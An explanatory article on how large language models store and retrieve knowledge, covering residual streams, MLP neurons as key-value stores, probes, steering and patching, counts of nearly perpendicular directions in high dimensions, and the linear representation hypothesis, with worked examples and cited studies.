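# How large neural networks store knowledge in high-dimensional representations and keep it usable

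## Where a language model keeps what it knows

A large language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude write whole answers by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Good predictions require knowledge. Nothing in the grammar of "The capital of France is" favours Paris over Lyon, so a model that completes the sentence correctly must hold the fact somewhere. The model learns the fact during training, which adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time to improve the predictions, and the fact is stored among those numbers. Interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work, tries to find out where the fact is stored and how the network retrieves it when needed.

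While a language model runs, it turns each piece of text into a list of a few thousand numbers, and its later steps work on those lists. Yet the model can tell apart far more than a few thousand people, places, proteins and programming languages. Geometry explains much of how it can do this.

### Vectors, with three coordinates

A vector is a list of numbers, called coordinates, and its dimension is how many coordinates it has. A vector with three coordinates can be drawn as an arrow in space. The arithmetic is the same with several thousand coordinates, even though nobody can draw the arrow.

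The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For $x = (2, 1, 2)$ and $u = (2, 2, 1)$, it is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is √9 = 3 for both $x$ and $u$. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors, here 8/9, or about 0.89. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they point in opposite directions. So $x$ and $u$ nearly line up, while $x$ and $v = (1, 2, -2)$ are perpendicular, since their inner product is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0.

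Suppose that a model has computed $x$ for some piece of text, and that $u$ is the direction that goes with the property "this is about France". The inner product of 8 is then a linear read-out, a weighted sum of the coordinates that measures how strongly the property is present. A threshold, say 5, turns it into a yes or no. All three coordinates of $x$ contribute to the sum, so no single one means "France". The individual axes also have no special standing in the space of vectors that a real model's layers pass along. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that one could rotate that space, rotate the matrices that act on it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

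### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. "The capital of France is" becomes five tokens if each word is one token. The model looks up each token's vector in a table. Each of these five vectors starts a residual stream, the running vector at one text position that every layer reads from and writes to. A layer reads by taking inner products with the running vector and writes by adding another vector to it.

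The vectors then pass through several dozen blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attention head compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and converts the comparisons into weights that sum to one. The head then linearly transforms the vectors from those positions, multiplies them by their weights, and adds the sum to the vector at the current position. The vector at "is" initially contains little beyond the word itself, and attention adds information about France and the request for a capital. Since attention uses only the current and earlier positions, the last position is the only one that can draw on the entire prompt, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language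 Models* (2026) explains, and the model predicts the next token from the vector there.

The feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It contains thousands of MLP neurons. Each neuron has a fixed input vector and a fixed output vector. It takes the inner product of its input vector with the residual stream, and if the result is large enough it fires and adds its output vector in proportion. Give a neuron the input vector $u$ from above, a threshold of 5 and the output vector (0, 1, −1). On $x$ it fires with strength 8 − 5 = 3, adds (0, 3, −3), and leaves (2, 4, −1) behind. Leaving thresholds aside, as many recent models do, the whole block computes

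$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x \cdot w^{\mathrm{in}}_i)\, w^{\mathrm{out}}_i ,$$

where $g$ is the firing rule and the sum runs over all the neurons.

A neuron of this kind can hold a fact, or a piece of one. Many researchers treat the MLP as a key-value store, as *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes. The input vector is the key that recognises a pattern, and the output vector is the value that comes back. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest possible case, in which a single large weight connects a "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. Real facts are rarely stored this simply, and their location varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLP layers matter most in GPT-type models but found that Qwen, a Chinese family, stores facts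 more in its attention modules. Attention modules also consist of trained numbers, so the facts are still stored permanently.

After the last block, the model takes the inner product of the vector at "is" with one scoring vector for each token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities, and "Paris" comes out on top. The vector that gets scored is just the starting vector plus everything that the heads and neurons have added, a point that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes as

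$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \text{all updates up to block } \ell .$$

Because each word's score is an inner product, researchers can split the score for "Paris" into the contributions of individual components. They can also score a vector from a middle layer to see which words already score highly.

Some 2026 models differ from this sketch. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel copies, though each layer still works on a vector of the usual size. In Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, layers can also read from the residual streams of earlier layers (*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, 2026). Neither change affects the distinction that matters most for what follows.

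### Two stores

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. They include the lookup table, the attention matrices, the neurons' input and output vectors, and the scoring vectors. They stay the same for every prompt. An activation vector is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer and one text position for a given input. It lasts only while the model is working on that text. All the activation vectors a layer could produce make up its latent space, or representation space, which has one axis per coordinate.

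Changing "France" to "Japan" in the prompt doesn't change any of the weights. It changes only the vectors at the last two positions, because attention at "The", "capital" and "of" doesn't reach the fourth word. The fact about Paris is still in the weights, but the model no longer writes it into a vector. When a prompt supplies a fact of its own, such as the name of the user's dog, that fact is in the activations but not in the weights.

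The two stores also differ enormously in size. Kimi (2026) calls Kimi K3 the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. The table compares the figures from its model card, *Kimi K3*, with those for DeepSeek's two V4 models.

| Model | Weights | Weights active per token | Layers | Coordinates per vector ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 43 | 4,096 |
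| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 61 | 7,168 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 93 | 7,168 |

The third column is smaller than the second because these models split their MLPs into many "experts" and send each token through a few of them, 16 out of 896 in Kimi K3. From the first row to the last, the number of weights grows about tenfold, while the number of coordinates in the vector less than doubles. Kimi K3 has roughly 390 million weights for every coordinate of its residual stream.

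DeepSeek reports that its Flash model does worse than its Pro model on tests of knowledge, which it attributes to Flash's smaller number of parameters. Flash gets comparable results on reasoning when it has a larger thinking budget. This is what one would expect if facts take up weights, but the explanation is the developer's and doesn't come from a controlled experiment, and Pro also has wider vectors.

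How much a model can store is therefore two questions, with different units. For the weights, the question is how many bits of fact training can store in each parameter. For the activation vector, it is how many features a vector with $d$ coordinates can represent separately, and how many can be active at once before they become hard to tell apart. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". The vector is crowded. Elhage and colleagues observe that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, then, a hundred times as many neurons as there are dimensions could have written to the same vector, and whatever they add stays until a later layer removes it.

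### Probes, steering and patching

Nobody can tell that 7,168 numbers represent France by looking at them. Researchers mostly use three tools to interpret the numbers, and it is easy to mistake one tool's result for another's.

A probe is a simple read-out, usually linear, that researchers fit to predict a property from activation vectors. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table" as an example. Researchers compute a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation vector at the last word, then test whether a high value predicts that the subject is plural. If it does on new sentences, the information is present in the vector. The network may not use that information, since a property can be readable merely because it correlates with something else that the network does use. A probe can also learn the task with little help from the representation.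 One check is to fit the same probe to randomised labels and measure how well it does.

Steering means adding a direction to the activation vector and observing how the output changes. In Levine's example, a vector steers toward the plural if adding it makes "are" more likely relative to "is". With the toy numbers, $x + u = (4, 3, 3)$, and the France read-out rises from 8 to 17. If the behaviour shifts as expected, that is good evidence that later layers respond to the direction. It is weaker evidence about ordinary inputs, because adding a large vector can produce activations that no real text would, and Levine calls the technique often brittle. Sometimes the same direction works for both probing and steering. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several public chat models, where a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request and can also be used to turn refusal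 on or off.

Patching replaces part of an activation vector with the value it takes on a different input. Suppose the other input gives $y = (1, 2, -2)$, whose read-out along $u$ is 4. To patch only the France component, compute

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot u}{|u|^2}\,u + \frac{y \cdot u}{|u|^2}\,u .$$

The read-out of $x'$ is 4, and the part of $x$ perpendicular to $u$ is unchanged. A researcher can also replace a component's whole output with its output from another run. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing an MLP's output this way flips the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Because the new value comes from a real input, a change in behaviour is the best evidence of the three that this component plays a causal role in this computation. The evidence covers little beyond the chosen pair of prompts. A null result is harder to interpret, since later layers sometimes compensate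 for the damage and make an important component seem to have no effect.

### What "usable" means

Here, content in an activation vector counts as usable if later layers can read it and do different things with it depending on the task. Being present in the vector is not enough, because the vector might carry "France" in a form that serves only one fixed purpose. Being stored in the weights is not enough either, because a fact that is never retrieved into the activations has no effect on how the model processes the current prompt.

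The clearest test so far comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in July 2026. For each word in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated a direction that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later in the text. They then took prompts about France's capital, main language and continent, and made the same edit in each, swapping the amounts of "France" and "China" in the vector and leaving the rest unchanged. The model's answers changed to the correct ones for China, so several different computations were using the same representation of the country.

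The edit put the matching answer first in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, and in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Most failures came where the original concept had been only weakly present along its direction before the edit. Perhaps the model processes small numbers differently, or perhaps the researchers had the wrong directions for them, but this experiment cannot establish which.

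## How many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a space

In the three-coordinate example, $x$ and $v$ were perpendicular, so adding any amount of $v$ to a vector doesn't change that vector's inner product with $x$. A network that gave every feature its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, could therefore read each feature with no error from the rest. But a space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with 4,096 coordinates could represent only 4,096 features this way.

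A high-dimensional space can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, calls two vectors almost orthogonal at tolerance $\varepsilon$ if the cosine between them lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. A tolerance of 0.1 allows angles from 84 to 96 degrees. In two or three dimensions, that tolerance doesn't make room for any extra directions. In thousands of dimensions it can make room for a great many, because random directions there are already close to perpendicular.

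### Counting by chance

One way to pick a random direction in $d$ dimensions is to flip a coin for each coordinate and set it to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, which gives a vector of length 1. The cosine between two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms, each $+1/d$ or $-1/d$ with equal chance. Most of the terms cancel, so the sum has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$. In three dimensions that is 0.58, but in 4,096 dimensions it is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the angle within a degree of 90.

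Large cosines are therefore rare, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give the standard proof that turns this rarity into a count. The chance that one pair has a cosine beyond $\pm\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $m$ random directions there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair fails can't exceed the sum of the separate chances (this step is the union bound), and that sum is below $m^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this number is no more than 1, some draw must contain no bad pair at all, so a suitable arrangement exists. Solving for $m$ gives

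$$m = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4} .$$

For $d$ = 4,096 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the exponent is 10.24 and the count is about 28,000. That many directions form about 390 million pairs, and the bound puts the chance that any given pair fails at no more than about 1 in 390 million, so the expected number of failing pairs is at most about one. The true chance is lower than the bound, so the count is conservative.

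| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Angles allowed | Guaranteed directions, $d$ = 4,096 | Guaranteed directions, $d$ = 7,168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 87° to 93° | 13 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 84° to 96° | 28,000 | 61 million |
| 0.2 | 78° to 102° | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10³¹ |

A space holds exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but the number depends heavily on the tolerance, which is squared in the exponent. At 4,096 dimensions, allowing six more degrees on either side of perpendicular can multiply the count by about 20 trillion. At a tolerance of 0.05, the formula guarantees only 13 directions, far fewer than the 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones the space contains. The guaranteed number exceeds 4,096 only when the tolerance is above about 0.09.

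The formula gives a lower bound, and a careful arrangement can fit more directions than a random one. Garg and colleagues get an upper bound from a theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon, which implies that the exponent can't grow faster than a constant times $d\varepsilon^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The number of directions in the best possible arrangement is therefore still exponential in $d$ and still depends strongly on $\varepsilon$.

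Many accounts derive the count from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a 1984 result about compressing data. According to the lemma, a linear map can squeeze any $m$ points into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log m/\varepsilon^2$ while nearly preserving the distances between them. Start with $m$ perpendicular vectors in $m$ dimensions and squeeze them. Lengths and distances fix inner products, because

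$$a \cdot b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|a|^2 + |b|^2 - |a-b|^2\right),$$

so the squeezed vectors are still nearly perpendicular. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, works through this argument step by step. It gives the same kind of growth with a poorer constant: the best proven version that Guha cites has $d\varepsilon^2/8$ in the exponent, which cuts the 28,000 directions to 167. Luisto likewise warns that the lemma tends to give weak estimates below several thousand dimensions.

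### What overlap costs

Suppose that $k$ features are active, each with strength 1, and that the activation vector $h$ is the sum of their unit-length directions $a_1, \dots, a_k$. Reading the first feature along its own direction gives

$$a_1 \cdot h = 1 + \sum_{j=2}^{k} a_1 \cdot a_j .$$

The 1 is the signal and the sum is interference. With random directions, each term in the sum is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size and has a random sign. The terms partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number and is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. Fifty active features in 4,096 dimensions produce interference of about 0.11.

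Whether that noise is small enough depends on how many features the model has, but the number active at once can matter more. Suppose a read-out above 0.5 counts as "present". If the noise follows a bell curve, an absent feature crosses that threshold about three times in a million, so a model with a million possible features would produce about three false alarms per vector. With 200 features active, the noise doubles to 0.22 and the false alarms rise to roughly 12,000.

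These figures are for the typical case. In the worst case, all 49 other features overlap the first with a cosine of 0.1 and the same sign, so the interference is 4.9, almost five times the signal. Preventing this for every possible combination of features requires a wider vector, and how much wider depends on the decoder.

Perhaps a cleverer arrangement could get rid of the overlap. It can't. Put all the inner products of $m$ unit vectors into an $m \times m$ table. Every diagonal entry is 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to $m$. In $d$ dimensions at most $d$ of them are nonzero, and their squares have the smallest sum when they are all equal, namely $m^2/d$. The squared entries of the table have that same sum. Subtracting the diagonal leaves

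$$\sum_{i \neq j} (a_i \cdot a_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac{m(m-d)}{d} .$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, check this bound on five directions in a plane, where the right-hand side is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. A regular pentagon, which toy networks also learn, meets the bound exactly. Each direction is 72 degrees from two others, with a squared cosine of 0.0955, and 144 degrees from the remaining two, with a squared cosine of 0.6545. The squared cosines add up to 1.5 for each direction and 7.5 for all five.

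Averaging the same bound over the pairs gives the Welch bound, which limits how small the largest overlap can be:

$$\max_{i \neq j} |a_i \cdot a_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}} .$$

For the pentagon, the Welch bound is 0.61, but the largest overlap is 0.81. No other set of five directions in the plane has a smaller maximum, so the Welch bound cannot always be achieved.

When $m$ is much larger than $d$, the Welch bound approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is the typical overlap of random directions. A million random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a total squared overlap less than half a percent above the minimum. Arranging the directions carefully can reduce the number of pairs with the largest overlaps, but it barely changes the average squared overlap. So when each feature is read out along its own direction, careful arrangement would barely reduce the $\sqrt{k/d}$ noise.

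### Directions, messages and recoverable values

Shi and colleagues list seven different meanings of "capacity" in the literature, and confusing them leads to very different answers about the same vector. The count above is the number of directions that fit within a given limit on pairwise overlap. It does not determine how much information the vector holds.

The number of distinguishable states a vector can take depends on numerical precision. If each of its $d$ coordinates lies between $-R$ and $R$, and the hardware can distinguish values at least $\delta$ apart, the vector can take at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^d$ such states. With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could encode any finite text in its decimal places, so the number of dimensions alone sets no limit. Real models, however, have finite precision. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers has 32,768 bits, enough in principle to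 encode about 1,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256, as Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*.

They then tested how much of that room a model can use. They froze the model's weights and adjusted one input vector until the model reproduced a chosen text from it. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The vector supplied about 4,900 bits beyond what the model could have predicted without it, or 7% of the 65,536 bits in its 4,096 sixteen-bit coordinates. With random words, the maximum length fell to 792 tokens, but the number of bits stayed nearly the same. The vector was optimised using the text itself, and recovering the text required running the whole network for each token. The experiment does not show that a layer could pick out 1,568 separate features with inner products.

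Even well-spread directions don't guarantee that feature values can be recovered. Shi and colleagues give an example with three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, as far apart as three can be. These directions sum to zero, so when all three features are equally active, the vector is the same as when none are, and no decoder can tell the two cases apart. The number of recoverable features therefore depends on which combinations occur and how often.

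### Real activations don't fill the space evenly

Real activation vectors lean toward shared directions, whereas everything so far treats all $d$ dimensions as equally available. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, took the last activation vector of each of 10,000 prompts and found an average cosine between prompts of around 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and around 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. Random vectors would have an average cosine of zero. These cosines are between whole activation vectors, though, which can be similar simply because the same features are active in both.

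In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured how many dimensions the vectors occupy after their common average is removed. They calculated the effective rank of 10 million vectors of each type by taking the spread of the data along each principal direction, converting the spreads into shares of the total, and taking the exponential of the shares' entropy. Equal spread along 4,096 directions gives an effective rank of 4,096, and spread along only one gives 1. The effective rank was about 90% of the full dimension for the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and about 60% for attention outputs.

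Other researchers report numbers that look incompatible with this, but both figures could be right. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the peak intrinsic dimension of six models at 19 to 22, which is 1–3% of their 768 to 2,048 coordinates. Intrinsic dimension counts the independent ways a point can move while staying among the data, and researchers estimate it from distances between near neighbours. Data with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread over many more dimensions, just as a long thread wound through a room has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but spreads over all three of the room's dimensions.

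The low figure is less reliable, however. Schulte and Rügamer show that the usual estimators give values far too low when the true dimension is high. They also prove that the true intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next, whereas the estimates rise through the early layers, so the estimates can't be tracking it. They seem to track how broadly variance spreads over linear directions instead. The estimates also depend on the text sampled. In Qwen3-8B, nouns appear to occupy more dimensions than prepositions, but Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) found in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* that the order reverses once both samples contain 25 words with 400 occurrences each. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, reports fewer than 20 effective dimensions close to the direction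 of the predicted token, regardless of model width, but used small sets of prompts with one-word answers, which may not vary in many more than 20 ways.

Linear spread is the more relevant measure for counting feature directions, and even a modest loss of it can greatly reduce the count. If a layer's outputs stayed entirely within 60% of 4,096 dimensions, the number of directions guaranteed at a tolerance of 0.1 would fall from 28,000 to about 470. Effective rank isn't a hard boundary, so this calculation only illustrates how sensitive the formula is to the number of dimensions.

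### An attempt to measure the tolerance

The formula depends on $\varepsilon$, which nobody sets when building a model. Guha tried to estimate it from trained transformers by computing the cosine between every pair of token vectors in the lookup tables of dozens of open models. Most of the cosines are near zero, but related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" have higher ones. For each model, Guha took the mean plus two standard deviations as $\varepsilon$, the overlap allowed between unrelated directions. The resulting values fell into two groups, one below 0.1 and one above 0.2. Nearly all the models in the upper group use the same table to look up input tokens and score output tokens, and Guha gives no capacity for them.

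To relate $\varepsilon$ to the number of directions that fit, Guha used an optimiser to spread up to 32,000 vectors as far apart as possible in up to 4,096 dimensions, then fitted a curve to the results. The fourth column below shows the baseline $\varepsilon$ that random directions would have on the same measure.

| Model | $d$ | Measured $\varepsilon$ | Random directions | Guha's estimate of capacity |
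|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 0.031 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.055 | 0.031 | 6.4 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 7,168 | 0.059 | 0.024 | 1.2 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 0.022 | 44 million |
| Llama 2 70B | 8,192 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 0.016 | 122 billion |

The estimates in the last column are not very reliable. The 40 million for Llama 2 7B is an extrapolation to more than a thousand times the size of the largest set that Guha optimised, and Guha's simpler curve, fitted to the same data, gives about 2 billion. Guha also argues that training must pack vectors more tightly than chance, since random packing allows only 277 directions at Llama 2 7B's tolerance and the model has 32,000 tokens. But the limit of 277 assumes that every pair stays within the tolerance, while a cut-off at two standard deviations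 lets a few percent of pairs exceed it. Random directions score 0.031 on Guha's measure however many there are, so the model's tokens overlap about twice as much as random directions would.

Guha concedes that the threshold is a rule of thumb and that the absolute numbers are unreliable, but defends the estimates as a way to compare models. Even the comparisons look doubtful, because the two 70B models have the same width, yet the older one's estimated capacity is nearly 200 million times larger because its token vectors overlap more. The estimates also use vectors from the lookup table, before any layer has run, and assume that feature directions deeper in the network overlap to the same degree. Guha says that measuring the intermediate layers would be the most direct way to test this assumption.

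## The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Counting nearly perpendicular directions matters only if networks really do give their features directions. The claim that they do is the linear representation hypothesis. On this hypothesis, the activation vector for a text $t$ is approximately

$$h(t) = z_1(t)\,a_1 + z_2(t)\,a_2 + \dots + z_m(t)\,a_m ,$$

where $z_i(t)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the text and $a_i$ is that feature's direction. The strengths change from text to text, but the directions don't. Translating a sentence into French should therefore shift its activation vector in the same direction whether the sentence is about football or tax law.

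Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a weak form of the hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent every feature they use this way. The strong form is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A milder version, that nearly all features are directions, allows for a few counterexamples, but nobody can calculate the proportion without a full list of a network's features, which doesn't exist. The weak form has plenty of support, as researchers have found directions for the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude of places, the release dates of books and security flaws in code.

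### Writing vectors and reading vectors

Garg and colleagues split the hypothesis into two claims. The first, linear representation, is that the network builds the vector according to the formula above. The second, linear accessibility, is that each feature also has another vector $b_i$, whose inner product $b_i \cdot h$ is always within a small error of the feature's strength $z_i$. An MLP neuron starts by taking an inner product, so the next layer can pick up a linearly accessible feature in a single step.

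The first claim can hold without the second. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart satisfy the formula, but no decoder can always recover their strengths. Garg and colleagues prove that linear accessibility also requires more dimensions in general.

They illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose that a network writes "cat" along $a_{\text{cat}} = (1, 0)$ and "happy" along $a_{\text{happy}} = (1, 1)$, which are 45 degrees apart. A text with "cat" at strength 2 and "happy" at strength 3 gives

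$$h = 2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1) = (5, 3) .$$

Reading "cat" along the direction that wrote it gives 5, because the result also includes the value of "happy". Reading it along $b_{\text{cat}} = (1, -1)$ gives 5 − 3 = 2, and reading "happy" along $b_{\text{happy}} = (0, 1)$ gives 3, both of which are correct. Each reading vector is perpendicular to the other feature's writing vector and has an inner product of 1 with its own. The two writing vectors overlap heavily, but this causes no interference, because interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading vector and another's writing vector.

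Garg and colleagues give an extreme example of this. Their construction uses many nearly perpendicular vectors $c_i$ of length 1, and two more, $p$ and $q$, that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Feature $i$ has the writing vector $c_i + 3p$ and the reading vector $c_i + 3q$. Any two writing vectors point almost the same way, with a cosine of about 0.9, and each is almost perpendicular to its own reading vector, with a cosine of about 0.1. The read-outs still work because the shared parts $3p$ and $3q$ are nearly perpendicular. This construction depends on long vectors, here of length √10. If all the writing and reading vectors have a length close to 1, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, and different features must be nearly perpendicular.

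A probe that reads a feature accurately may not provide a good direction for steering. Later layers may also still distinguish two features whose writing vectors have a large cosine similarity.

### From word arithmetic to a causal inner product

The idea that concepts are directions became prominent through word vectors. In 2013 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues found that in a small recurrent language model, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". If the step from "man" to "woman" is about the same as the step from "king" to "queen", that step is a direction for gender. However, Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, scored 75% on one collection of analogies but below 30% on a larger one.

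Word vectors of this kind are the same in every sentence. Researchers used linear probes to extend the idea to the activation vectors inside deep networks, where the results can depend on how they define the feature. Lee and colleagues describe one example, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. When Neel Nanda and colleagues fitted linear probes to tell black discs from white ones, the probes were right only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my disc" against "your disc" reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. Which colour counts as "mine" switches with every move, so a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, and a weighted sum can't combine those two facts in the required way.

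By then, researchers were using "linear" in at least three senses, which Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) call subspace, measurement and intervention in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace sense, pairs of words that differ only in one concept all differ along the same direction. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can measure the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. None of these senses obviously implies the others. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the similar point that, in image models, a linear classifier may separate the values of a concept even though no consistent direction leads from one value to another.

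Park and colleagues proved that the three senses are connected at the last layer. Let $h$ be the final activation vector and $g_y$ the scoring vector for the word $y$. The model's probability for $y$ is proportional to $e^{h \cdot g_y}$, so

$$\log \frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot (g_{\text{queen}} - g_{\text{king}}) .$$

The difference between the two scoring vectors is therefore a reading vector for gender. If "woman" minus "man" and the French "reine" minus "roi" are parallel to it, the same direction works for all three pairs, and word arithmetic and probing give the same direction.

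The writing vector instead comes from the context, as the difference between the final vectors for "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Adding it should change the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of French against English, so it has to be perpendicular to the reading vector for French. This is the same condition that separated "cat" from "happy". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently, as gender and language do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

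Ordinary angles can't reveal which reading vector goes with which writing vector, because training doesn't fix them. Anyone could stretch all the final activation vectors and apply the opposite stretch to the scoring vectors, and every probability would stay the same. Park and colleagues therefore define a new inner product, the causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular. They estimate it from the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the scoring vectors over the whole vocabulary:

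$$\langle u, v \rangle_C = u^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v .$$

The reasoning behind this choice is that learning that a randomly chosen vocabulary word is French tells one very little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption does not settle the inner product completely, and Park and colleagues take the simplest version that satisfies it. Multiplying a reading vector by $\Sigma^{-1}$ then gives the matching writing vector, up to scale. In the cat example, the matrix that does this is

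$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

which turns the reading vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1) into the writing vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Park and colleagues tested the account on Llama 2 7B. They found directions for gender, translation, plurals and countries' capitals, among others, but not for the relation of part to whole. They also built working probes and steering vectors from pairs of words.

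The original account leaves out some concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that it needs pairs of single tokens, and that the untruth of "The earth is flat" can't be traced to any single token. Such pairs can also be ambiguous. For example, "king" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in their first letter and in their rank as playing cards. Nguyen and Leng instead take the differences between activation vectors for contrasting prompts, scale each difference to a standard length, and average them. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extend the original account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "animal".

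Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for the hypothesis. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the pattern appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, so unrelated concepts should look perpendicular whether or not the hypothesis is right. Successful interventions are better evidence, because intervening along a random direction would rarely change the gender of the next word and nothing else.

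### Why training would produce directions

The way a model turns vectors into probabilities may favour representing concepts as directions, even though the training objective does not explicitly require it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, analyse a simplified world in which every context and every next word reflects a set of yes-or-no concepts. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open.

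Suppose the odds of a male word against a female one are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then, by the equation for "queen" and "king", the difference between their scoring vectors has the same inner product with each of these context vectors as the difference between the scoring vectors for "woman" and "man". The two differences are therefore identical within the space that the context vectors span, so gender has one direction there. The assumption holds when the concepts are statistically independent, but many concepts in real text are not.

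Their second argument concerns contexts that determine the gender. In these contexts, the wrong word should have a probability of zero, which the model can approach but never reach, so training keeps pushing the log-odds further. Gradient descent, the standard training method, is known to settle in this situation on the direction that separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. Every pair of words that differs only in gender poses the same separation problem, so the differences between the paired words' vectors gradually turn toward the same direction. The proof covers a simplified part of training, with the context vectors held fixed. In simulations that trained both the context vectors and the word vectors, linear structure appeared even when Jiang and colleagues generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

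Jiang and colleagues assume that the next word reveals the value of every concept. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop that assumption, since many combinations of feelings could produce "This is amazing!". They show that the final activation vector is approximately

$$h \approx A\,\ell + b ,$$

where $\ell$ lists the logarithms of the probabilities that the context gives to each combination of concept values, and $A$ and $b$ are fixed. Changing one concept changes $\ell$ and so moves $h$ along a direction set by $A$, which links word arithmetic, probing and steering. The approximation is good only when the text almost determines the underlying concepts.

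Linear structure may not depend on the particular training run either. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem about models that agree on the probability of every text. Under certain conditions, either all of these models have a given linear property of this kind or none do.

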